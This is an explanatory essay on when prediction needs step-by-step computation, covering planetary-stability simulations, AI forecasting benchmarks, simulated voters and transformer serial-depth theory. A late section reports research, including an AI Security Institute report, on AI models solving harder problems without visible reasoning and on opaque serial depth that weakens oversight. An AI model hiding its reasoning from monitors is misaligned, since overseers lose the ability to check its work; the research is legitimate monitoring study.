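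Later estimates agree with the 1%. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022) adds two sets of 2,750 simulations. Combined with earlier sets, they show that the risk grows exponentially between 1.3 and 5 billion years from now. The earliest instability in any full simulation came after 1.3 billion years. *Mercury's chaotic secular evolution as a subdiffusive process* (2023) pools 9,601 runs, including those of Laskar and Gastineau, and extends 1,000 of the newer ones to 40 billion years. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (September 2026) still puts the risk at about 1%.

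All of these simulations treat the solar system as isolated. According to *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025), the estimates may be incomplete because passing stars can speed up the chaotic changes in the inner planets' orbits.

Instability in the next three billion years is so rare that a few thousand ordinary runs can't measure its probability well. *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics* (2021) gets better estimates from the same amount of computing. Methods of this kind copy the runs that seem to be heading for the rare event, drop some others, and correct the final count for the copying. They still simulate step by step, but spend less time on runs that stay stable.

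### Splitting one future among processors

Thousands of simulations can run in parallel, but a single simulation of five billion years takes about 300 billion steps of six simulated days, and each step needs the result of the one before. In *Mean-element Parareal*, Hippke (2026) found a way to divide one such simulation among many processor cores.

The method cuts time into slices of 986 years. A fast calculation first estimates the state of the planets at the start of every slice, and each core then simulates its own slice in full. Where the end of one slice doesn't match the start of the next, the program corrects the starting states and the cores run again. Three or four rounds are usually enough.

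The approximate calculation has to follow changes in the size of each inner planet's orbit to about one part in 100 million, because an orbit that is slightly too small makes the planet go round slightly too fast. For Mercury, this error builds up over the about 4,100 orbits it completes in one slice. Hippke reached this accuracy with little computation by removing the short-term wobbles from the orbits, using a technique related to the averaged equations.

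Hippke's parallel method simulates five billion years of planetary motion in 52 minutes on 64 cores, compared with 5.8 hours on one core. The parallel method that Gonzalez and colleagues tested saved no time on the chaotic Lorenz system. Hippke's works on the planets partly because the program finishes one batch of 64 time slices before starting the next, and each batch covers only about 63,000 years, which gives chaos little time to amplify errors. The number of steps that must run one after another therefore falls by a factor of about seven, although the total work rises. The speedup is useful to astronomers, but it isn't a shortcut because it is only a constant factor.

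### A learned shortcut for planetary stability

Astronomers often know the orbits of planets around other stars only roughly. They can rule out some of the possible orbits because those would soon have led to a collision or an ejection. Simulating one candidate for a billion orbits of its innermost planet takes about seven hours on one core, and there may be thousands of candidates.

Tamayo, Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the long-term stability of compact multiplanet systems*, trained a model called SPOCK to answer the question up to 100,000 times faster. It works on systems of three or more closely spaced planets, in three steps:

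1. It simulates the first 10,000 orbits.
2. It reduces this short run to ten numbers. They measure, for example, how quickly two nearly identical copies of the system move apart, how elongated the orbits would have to be to cross, and how strong the nearest resonance is. In a resonance, two planets' periods are close to a simple ratio such as 3:2, so their pulls on each other can build up.
3. An ensemble of decision trees turns the ten numbers into a probability that the system survives a billion orbits.

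The trees learned from about 100,000 three-planet systems that the researchers had simulated in full, which took about 1.5 million core-hours. Nearly all of the simulation therefore took place in advance. The researchers tested SPOCK on new systems, some of them quite unlike its training data:

| Test systems | Stable systems that SPOCK called stable | Unstable systems that SPOCK called stable |
|---|---|---|
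| Three planets, in or near a resonance | 85% | 10% |
| Three planets, random spacing | 94% | 10% |
| Five equal planets, equally spaced | 94% | 6% |

Some errors are unavoidable. When the researchers shifted a starting state by one part in 100 billion and reran the full simulation, the time until instability typically changed by a factor of about two and a half, so a system near the billion-orbit boundary can survive in one run and break up in the other.

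SPOCK also failed badly on some real systems. For Kepler-307, it classified 87% of the unstable candidates as stable. Astronomers had already used the timing of the planets' passages in front of their star to tightly constrain the combination of eccentricities that SPOCK relies on most, so the remaining candidates had nearly the same values for SPOCK's ten numbers whether or not they were stable. SPOCK failed on all six systems of this kind that the researchers tried.

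A billion orbits is also a short time, since many known systems are over 100 billion orbits old. A billion orbits of Mercury take about 240 million years. SPOCK correctly classifies the solar system as stable for that long, but this is not evidence for or against the 1% risk, because the earliest known instability comes after 1.3 billion years.

Cranmer, Tamayo and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian neural network predicts the dissolution of compact planetary systems*, then predicted when a system will become unstable. Their neural network also starts with 10,000 simulated orbits, but it takes 100 snapshots of them as input and learns its own summary features. It outputs a range of likely times. For resonant systems, the middle of that range was typically wrong by a factor of about ten, while chaos would limit even an ideal predictor to a factor of about 2.7. The network was trained only on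 three-planet systems, but it also predicted the five-planet systems well when it was applied to each group of three neighbouring planets separately and the earliest predicted instability was used.

In *SPOCK 2.0*, Thadhani, Ba and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of the systems in SPOCK's original training data were duplicates and that a few systems that had lost a planet were labelled stable. They cleaned the data and adjusted the length of the short simulation to each system. The chance that SPOCK rates a random stable system above a random unstable one rose from 94.3% to 95.0%.

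In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (October 2026), Alford, Gu and colleagues replaced most of such a network with short equations. In one test on equal planets with circular orbits, the equations were more accurate than the network. But their inputs are averages and variations measured over 10,000 simulated orbits, so they still require a short simulation. A formula that Antoine Petit and colleagues derived in 2020 needs only the starting orbits, and works well when those are circular and in one plane. But on the resonant systems used to test Cranmer's network, it was typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. No one has proved that the short simulation is necessary, but no one has found a good general substitute for it.

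Astronomers who use SPOCK have only partly checked its predictions. *The Barnard's Star Planetary System* (2026) reports one full simulation of four planets around a nearby star, which matched SPOCK's prediction that they are stable, but a single run from one set of starting positions is a weak test. *The true masses of radial-velocity exoplanets constrained by stability* (2026) warns that SPOCK's training set may not cover enough kinds of system, and that an inaccurate short simulation, such as one that omits relativity, could make its prediction wrong.

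### Three stars: the path or the odds

Three stars of similar mass move much less regularly than planets. They repeatedly pass close to one another until, almost always, one escapes and the other two remain as a pair. Researchers have looked for ways to predict both the stars' paths and the final outcome without simulating every step.

Breen, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Newton vs the machine*, trained a neural network to predict three stars' positions at a given time from their starting arrangement, in a single forward pass. They report accurate results up to 100 million times faster than Brutus, a leading simulator. But Brutus is unusually slow because it can calculate to any required precision, as *Advanced Techniques in Stability Analysis of Trans-Neptunian Objects* (2026) explains. The network also covered only motion in a plane over a limited period. It is a shortcut for questions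 close to its training examples, but the result doesn't show that a single pass can predict the motion of three stars for as long as they stay together.

In *A Statistical Solution to the Chaotic, Non-Hierarchical Three-Body Problem*, Stone and Leigh (2019) calculated the probability of each outcome instead of the stars' paths. They assumed that the stars' chaotic motion erases every detail of the initial state except the conserved quantities, such as energy and angular momentum. The probability of each outcome is then proportional to the volume of possible positions and velocities the stars can have when they separate. This gives a formula for how often each kind of final pair occurs, without simulation.

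The formula's predictions were only roughly right, although the assumption is plausible. Kol argues that the probabilities depend on how fast systems leave the chaotic state, not on the volume they occupy, just as a container's leak depends on the flow through the hole. Researchers compared both theories with a million simulations for each set of masses. For stars of 10, 15 and 20 solar masses, the lightest escaped in 78.4% of the chaotic cases. Kol's theory also predicted 78.4%, while Stone and Leigh's predicted 87.2%. For stars of 12.5, 15 and 17.5 solar masses, the lightest escaped in 57.2% of cases, while Kol's theory predicted 56.2% and Stone and Leigh's predicted 63.9%.

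Neither theory covers every encounter. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) traces the chaos to phases in which all three stars interact at close range. If a star merely flies past a pair, or directly replaces one of its members, the outcome still depends on the starting state. To use Kol's theory, researchers therefore need to know how often an encounter becomes chaotic, which they measure with simulations. These can be short because they only have to follow the first few close passes, not the whole path to the final escape.

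### How much simulation each question needs

Statistics can also answer questions about the spacing of planets. *Carving Out the Inner Edge of the Period Ratio Distribution* (2025) examines how collisions remove planets that are too close together. It used SPOCK, which needed about 50 core-hours instead of the roughly 3 million that full simulations would have taken. *Intra-system Uniformity through Planetary Embryo Accumulation* (2026) simulated 1,000 young systems and found that 91% of neighbouring planets were at least about 10 mutual Hill radii apart after the collisions. A mutual Hill radius is roughly the distance within which two planets' gravity matters more than their star's. An astronomer can apply that figure to a similar system without simulating it.

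How much simulation a single planetary system needs therefore depends on the question. The table gives the least that known methods require, though nobody has proved that this much is necessary.

| Question | Least simulation known to be enough |
|---|---|
| Where exactly will a planet be? | For the solar system, none for the next few thousand years, and a full simulation for up to tens of millions of years. Beyond about 100 million years, no simulation can give a reliable answer. |
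| Will the system survive a billion orbits? | About 10,000 orbits, if the planets are closely spaced and a probable answer is enough. |
| How likely is a collision? | For Mercury, about a thousand runs over the whole period for a rough estimate. Averaged equations make each run about 1,000 times faster, but can't follow the collision itself. |
| How far apart will neighbouring planets typically be? | None for a rough answer, if the system resembles those that astronomers have already simulated. |

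## Forecasting elections, wars and markets

Astronomers can simulate the planets because they know the equations of motion and have measured the starting state very accurately. Nobody has equations for an election or a war, and much of the starting state is what people privately know and intend. People still forecast these events, and by late 2026 AI systems forecast them about as well as the best human forecasters.

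### What people ask

Public forecasting sites show what people want predicted. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and people predict events in the coming months. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from such platforms and from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. ForecastBench generates other questions automatically from databases of prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

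The table sorts ten questions from these sources by what answering them mainly requires. The questions are examples, not a survey, and some could fit more than one category.

| Question | What an answer mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Will people widely attribute a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025? | A base rate, meaning how often such things happen |
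| How many vehicles will Tesla deliver in the first quarter of 2026? | A trend |
| Will a winning bot beat Metaculus's professional forecasters before the third quarter of 2025? | A trend |
| How will the Nepali elections turn out? | A trend, from polls and earlier results |
| Where will March 2026 rank among the warmest Marches on record? | A trend, plus the known effect of ocean temperatures |
| What will US gasoline cost on average in April 2026? | A known mechanism, since changes in oil prices soon reach the pump |
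| Will Grok 4 come out before the end of 2025? | A run of dependent events |
| Will OpenAI file to go public before 15 March 2026? | A run of dependent events |
| Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026? | A run of dependent events |
| Will the US attack Iran? | A run of dependent events |

The questions about Nepal and Iran come from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses the contest.

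Simulation looks most useful for the last four questions, because each decision depends on earlier ones. But nobody knows the rule that leads from one step to the next, so forecasters usually rely on news and on how often similar situations have led to the event. For example, when Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the price on a prediction market jumped to between 95% and 99%. Traders could rely on what Musk knew instead of working out how the remaining development would go.

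The best starting point for a forecast is often to assume that nothing will change. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes/no questions ended in No. Forecasting researchers usually score forecasts on such questions with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, half the range of the version described earlier. This score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and always answering 33% would have scored 0.22 in that tournament.

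Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, compared a base-rate method with more elaborate systems on ForecastBench. For an economic statistic or a share price, the base-rate method counts how often the value rose over past periods of the same length, then adjusts the result slightly. Its average score over 16 sets of questions was 0.1841. The best of the more elaborate systems, which chose a method for each question, scored 0.1839. However, those systems used fixed formulas in place of live language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning by a real model would help.

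Scores differed much more between topics. In one set, the base-rate method scored 0.111 on 200 questions about armed conflict. It scored 0.251 on 192 questions about financial prices, which is no better than always answering 50%. Markets are hard to predict this way because the method uses past prices, which traders have already acted on.

### How language models compare with people

Metaculus's spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, also answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on the other questions, and compared them with the Pros' combined forecast. The score for each question is

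100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it).

The bots' average score rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. Roughly speaking, they went from giving the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did to giving it 99% as much. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a further rise to −0.26. Neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from a tie. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

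ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the best model tested scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from markets and forecasting platforms, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

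The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this outdated baseline, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence of parity because the bots and Pros answered the same questions at about the same time.

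An active prediction market can be harder to match than a panel of experts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several language models had about twice the Brier score of a market (lower is better), even after allowing for traders being able to keep updating their forecasts. Traders can react to one another and bring in knowledge that the models lack. But models can add information to a market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 forecasts for busy markets. The system scored 0.126, the market 0.111, and a weighted average of the two 0.106.

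### What improves the forecasts

Access to recent news can greatly improve forecasts. In August 2025 Alur and colleagues ran their system on open markets with and without a search tool. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search (lower is better). Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%. The effect was far smaller on 498 older ForecastBench questions, where search improved the score from 0.123 to 0.114.

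A market price can partly replace search because it summarizes what traders have read. On 76 questions from prediction markets, giving the price to a model without search improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103 (lower is better). Repeating the price would have scored better still, at 0.096.

Bots also forecast better when they reason more. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much they reasoned, and the one that reasoned more won in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, on a scale where 0 is the average forecaster. Metaculus instructed the bots to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about. The bots did not use the extra serial steps of reasoning to simulate the coming months day by day.

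Averaging several forecasts helps because the averaged forecast gets a better Brier score than the individual forecasts do on average. Suppose two runs of a model give an event a 20% and a 60% chance. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while a single forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If the event happens, the two runs average 0.40 and the 40% forecast scores 0.36. The averaged forecast is better by 0.04 either way. In Alur and colleagues' tests, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.118 to 0.114. As with a weather ensemble, the extra runs add almost no serial depth.

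Weaker forecasters can make an average less accurate, though. In the summer tournament, the combined forecasts of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while those of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Language models' forecasts also tend to be too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues corrected this with a formula that, for example, turns a forecast of 70% into about 81%. This correction and a further round of searching to settle disagreements between runs lowered the score to 0.108, compared with the superforecasters' 0.111 on the same questions.

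### Simulated voters and consumers

Another approach is to build a population of language-model agents, each standing for one person, and ask them how they would vote or what they would buy. In 2023 the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, short descriptions of real respondents to a US election survey and had it complete a sentence about whom each person voted for. For the 2020 election, which took place after the model's training data ended, its answers matched the respondents' votes almost nine times out of ten.

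However, the descriptions included each person's party. More than nine out of ten Americans who identify with a major party usually vote for its presidential candidate, so predicting that people would vote for their party's candidate would have worked about as well for most respondents. The simulated share for Donald Trump was 47%, compared with 41% in the survey. Repeating the survey's 2016 figure of 48% would have been off by seven points instead of six.

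Adding agents would not have corrected this error, because agents that run on the same model share its mistakes. More agents reduce random error, which is about half a percentage point in a vote share with 10,000 independent agents, but they do not reduce a shared error of six points.

Better data about each person can help. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to an agent. The agents reproduced these people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Agents given only basic facts such as age, sex and political views reached 71%.

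These percentages look high partly because many people give the same answers. A correlation instead measures how well the agents capture differences between people. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University compared simulated and real participants in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, so the agents accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome.

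In all three projects, the agents mostly answered questions separately. In a simulated election campaign, they would also have to influence one another over many steps, and errors in their responses could build up as errors do in a weather model.

### When the data run out

Predictions about people can fail even with detailed records and good methods. The Fragile Families study followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Matthew Salganik and colleagues used its data for a prediction contest and published the results in 2020. Contestants received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

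The researchers scored predictions by the share of variance explained, where 0 is the score for predicting the average for every family and 1 is a perfect score. The best of 160 teams reached only about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well using three variables that described the mother when the child was born and a fourth that was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

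The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that better methods would have made little difference with these data. The outcomes might still be predictable from more or different data. Four thousand families is a small sample for estimating the effects of 13,000 variables, and the records may have left out the most important factors.

Success online is also difficult to predict. In 2016 the sociologist Duncan Watts and colleagues tried to predict how widely links would spread on Twitter. They had a huge amount of data on the users, the content and how earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half the variance. They also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network whose rules they knew completely. Even there, slight uncertainty about how appealing each post was made the predictions much worse.

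History happens only once, so nobody can see how else it might have gone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can restart a saved game many times and observe the range of outcomes.

Salganik, Peter Dodds and Watts had done something similar with people in 2006. Over 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned many visitors to one of eight separate groups, where they could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song came first in one group and 40th in another.

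Before the first download, no forecaster could have known which songs the early visitors would happen to choose. Waiting to see early choices can therefore improve a forecast more than additional computing. In 2014 Justin Cheng and colleagues used the first few shares of a photo on Facebook to predict whether the number of shares would double, and were right about 80% of the time.

### Why more simulation can't replace missing data

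Suppose many families have identical records but different outcomes. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those outcomes, and its expected squared error is their variance.

A simulation would have to fill in whatever the records leave out with random guesses. Even if its model of family life were perfect, one run would give only one of the possible outcomes. As a forecast, that single outcome would have an expected squared error of 2V, because the simulated family and the real one both vary around the average. The average of n independent runs has an expected squared error of

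V × (1 + 1/n).

With 100 runs this is 1.01V, and no number of runs can bring it below V. A more detailed simulation with more steps has the same limit if it starts from the same records.

The limit also applies to yes/no questions. If the available information makes an event 60% likely, the best possible forecast is 60%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. Weather ensembles have the same limit, since extra runs can't supply a missing measurement.

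More computation helps when a forecaster hasn't yet used everything in the data, which is probably why the bots that reasoned more did better. Even a perfect forecaster could be far from certain, so a poor score on social questions is not evidence that those questions are computationally irreducible.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Alur and colleagues mention that widely available AI forecasters could make later forecasting harder in financial markets. If everyone reads that a share will rise tomorrow, they buy it today, and the rise may be over by morning.

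A forecast is stable if it is still correct after people react to it. Suppose a candidate's vote share is 36% plus one fifth of whatever share a newspaper forecasts, because some voters prefer a likely winner. If the newspaper forecasts 46%, the candidate gets 45.2%. The stable forecast is 45%, since 36 + 45/5 = 45. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a stable forecast always exists if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

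The newspaper could find this forecast by trial and error. It would calculate that publishing 46% leads to a result of 45.2%, then that publishing 45.2% leads to 45.04%, and so on. This works only if readers' reactions are weak enough. Suppose instead that voters rally to the underdog, and the candidate's share is 119% minus one and a half times the forecast. Starting from 46%, the results are 50%, 44% and 53%, each further from the stable forecast of 47.6%. Anyone who knows the formula can solve for the stable forecast directly.

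Finding a stable prediction doesn't necessarily take many steps. It is harder to know how readers would respond to forecasts that nobody has published. This requires a model of the readers, and if they also react to one another, the predictor may have to simulate them. If they use AI forecasters, it also has to predict those systems' forecasts.

Some questions have no stable answer because publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a country will mobilize its army if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of an invasion at 30% or more. The chance is 10% if the country mobilizes and 60% if it doesn't. Any forecast below 30% makes the chance 60%, and any forecast of 30% or more makes it 10%, so every published number is wrong, and unlimited computing power would not help. Turing's program Contrary makes its predictor wrong in much the same way.

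Other questions have more than one stable answer. If depositors read that their bank is safe, they leave their money in and the bank survives, but if they read that it will fail, they withdraw and it fails. Both forecasts would be correct, so accuracy alone gives a forecasting system no basis for choosing the one that saves the bank.

A forecaster can often avoid these problems by answering privately or giving conditional forecasts. A forecast of "60% if you don't mobilize and 10% if you do" is correct whichever the country chooses. But Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

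## How a predictive AI answers when steps cannot be skipped

Computing cannot replace missing data about an election, but a question about an automaton can include all the data needed to answer it. Suppose someone gives a language model a starting row for Rule 110 and asks what colour a certain cell will be after 1,000 steps. The model needs only a shortcut or enough steps of computation. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the work in a single forward pass.

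### How deep a single pass is

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the serial steps in a pass by treating a neural network as a circuit. Each gate combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes ten levels of gates. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, the longest chain has at most 11,662 gates at the model's maximum input length. Halving the input would shorten the chain by only 20 gates.

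A layer can advance an automaton by several steps at once if it stores a table of their combined results, like the one for Rule 30. For a two-colour, nearest-neighbour rule, a table for k steps needs 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries. For k = 10 this is about 2.1 million, and 100 such layers cover 1,000 steps. To cover the same 1,000 steps with 50 layers, k must be 20, and each table needs about 2.2 trillion entries. For a million steps in 100 layers, k would be 10,000, and the number of entries in each table would have more than 6,000 digits.

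A network can avoid these tables if the rule has a shortcut, as Rule 90 does. Otherwise, it needs far more width to make up for too little depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth using only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights, which rules out giant tables.

### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer whose number of layers stays fixed as its input gets longer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. TC0 is the complexity class for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers.

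The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. An attention layer, for example, adds up contributions from all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the input. Threshold gates can add any number of values in a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit has a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each number inside the network has on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. This is enough to identify any token, but not to store a long input in one number. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical network uses.

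Predicting Rule 110 for every starting row is P-complete, so if TC0 does not contain all of P, no transformer with fixed weights can do it exactly in one pass once the rows are long enough. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, or even smaller than NC1, so the theorem does not by itself rule out single-pass prediction. The argument also applies only to exact answers on long inputs, and a large network may handle short ones easily.

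A simpler example is a puzzle in which a ball is under one of five cups, a list of instructions rearranges the cups many times, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't follow the ball through arbitrarily long lists unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal. With four cups, a fixed number of layers is enough, because the rearrangements of four objects break down into simpler parts in a way that those of five do not.

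Even the five-cup puzzle is easy to parallelize if the number of layers can grow. Combining the instructions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 1,024 instructions to one in ten rounds. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* treats the puzzle as known to lie outside TC0, but that also depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

At least one limit needs no such assumption. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and column. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside the most strictly defined version of TC0, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) places transformers inside that version. A transformer therefore can't compute the permanent of every large matrix in a single pass. However, computing the permanent appears to take an enormous amount of total work, so this limit is not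 evidence that the obstacle is a lack of serial steps.

### Written reasoning as serial computation

When a model reads back its own written reasoning, results from the last layer can return to the first, which is impossible within a single pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* compares reading and writing for a model with 96 layers. Reading 32,768 tokens takes 96 layers of computation in sequence, because the model processes all the tokens together, while writing that many takes 3,145,728 layers, because each token needs its own pass.

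In the cup puzzle, the model can write down the ball's position after each instruction, so each pass only needs to apply one instruction. Two groups of researchers proved in 2023 and 2024 that a transformer can solve any problem in P if it can write a number of tokens polynomial in the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies to transformers that can't read their own output. The 2023 and 2024 proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

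The text adds serial steps only if it carries intermediate results. Researchers have given models filler tokens, such as a list of numbers unrelated to the question. The model processes these tokens together, so they allow more parallel work but add no depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with enough filler can solve every problem in TC0, but they still can't solve any problem outside it.

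Filler can improve a model's accuracy. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. It got 45% right without filler and 51% with it.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Yuxi Liu and co-authors generalize from these results in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem inherently serial if it is outside NC, and they hypothesize that cellular automata, the motion of many bodies, decisions that depend on earlier decisions, and mathematical questions all pose such problems. They argue that progress on these problems requires more serial steps and that adding parallel computation is not enough.

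Some experiments support this. Liu and co-authors cite a 2025 comparison by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck on four sets of maths problems. With the same total number of tokens, a model did better when it wrote one long chain of reasoning than when it wrote several short ones and took a majority vote, which can't supply a step that every chain left out.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested networks on short programs in which each instruction may cause later ones to be skipped, so the earlier instructions must finish before anyone can know whether a later one will run. Transformers' performance fell sharply as the chains of instructions grew longer. A one-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that updates its memory after every input, kept working on much longer chains. Each input adds to the number of computations this kind of network does in sequence,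 which also makes it slower to train.

A network can look sequential without having much serial depth. State-space models also update a memory after each input, but the memory changes by a fixed linear rule. The updates can therefore be grouped and computed in parallel, like the additions in a long sum, so a single pass is again in TC0.

Liu and co-authors prove a similar result for diffusion models, which refine an answer over many rounds. If one refinement is in TC0 and the model is well trained, the error after T rounds shrinks roughly as d/T, where d measures how many ways the answer can vary. When d stays fixed as the problems get longer, a fixed number of rounds gives the right answer more than half the time. Running many copies and taking a majority vote makes the answer reliable without adding much depth. The task is therefore in TC0, even if the model originally used thousands of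 rounds.

The theorem doesn't apply when the answer grows with the problem, or when training gives the rounds some other purpose. In principle, a network could use the rounds to run any program. The theorem also uses a looser version of TC0, in which a suitable circuit must exist for each input length but may be very hard to find.

The hypothesis depends on P and NC being different. It also concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may solve most instances that arise in practice.

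Liu and co-authors also accept that a parallel method may give approximate answers that are good enough, but some approximations are as hard to compute as exact answers. One example is estimating the depth of the deepest gate with output 1 in a circuit with alternating levels of AND and OR gates. This problem is P-complete even if the estimate only has to be within a factor of 100, or any other fixed factor. The researchers turn it into a game where a player chooses between two circuits. If P differs from NC, every parallel strategy will earn less than 1% of the best possible reward in some games.

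### What models solve without visible reasoning

Models have become much better at answering hard questions without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. One reason for concern is that developers use written reasoning to check what a model is doing (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

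The institute tested how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Both times are estimates.

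This is a large improvement, but it doesn't remove the limit on depth. The time a student takes doesn't measure how many serial steps a problem requires. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes trying one approach after another, while a network can consider several in parallel or recognize the right one from training. Earlier models may also have used their few thousand dependent operations badly, so later models could improve a lot within the same limit. A better test of the limit would keep the type of problem the same and increase the number of dependent steps until the model failed, as Burtsev did with automata.

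Changes to a model's design can raise the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the longest chain of computation between points that people can read "opaque serial depth". In an ordinary language model, every written token is such a point, so the opaque depth is the depth of one pass. If the model passes its internal numbers directly to the next pass instead of writing text, the opaque depth grows with every pass. If it keeps unreadable notes between conversations, the opaque depth has no fixed limit.

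The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines a block of text over up to 48 rounds. Its opaque depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can understand the text between rounds, and at most 28.6 times if they can't, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). The model may not use all of this depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a standard for deciding, before a model is trained, what counts as readable. Roughly, an intermediate output counts if the model first learned to produce it as human language and later training did not give it another format.

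### Four ways to answer

When a model has no shortcut and a single pass has too few sequential steps to compute the answer, it can write out the steps, run a simulator, answer a coarser question or decline. The table compares these four options for the Rule 110 question with a random starting row. The cell's colour after 1,000 steps depends on 2,001 starting cells, and direct simulation takes a million cell updates.

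| Response | Cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the rows | About a million symbols, or nearly three hours at 100 symbols a second | With one wrong symbol per million on average, the chance of a record without mistakes is about 37%. |
| Run a simulator | A few lines of code and less than a second | Almost none, if the code and the input are correct |
| Give a probability | Almost nothing | About 57% for black is reasonable, but its expected Brier score is 0.245, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. |
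| Decline | Almost nothing | No false answer, but also no information |

The 57% comes from Rule 110's repeating background, the ether, in which eight of every 14 cells are black. The figure relies on the ether filling most of the row by step 1,000.

The simulator is clearly best for this question. Written steps are more useful when the process is short, or when the rule is easier to apply in words than in code. They also leave a record that someone can check, and not every mistake in the record changes the final answer.

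A simulator is much less useful for a war or an election, because the model would have to guess much of the rule, and a detailed simulation could make that guess look like a calculation.

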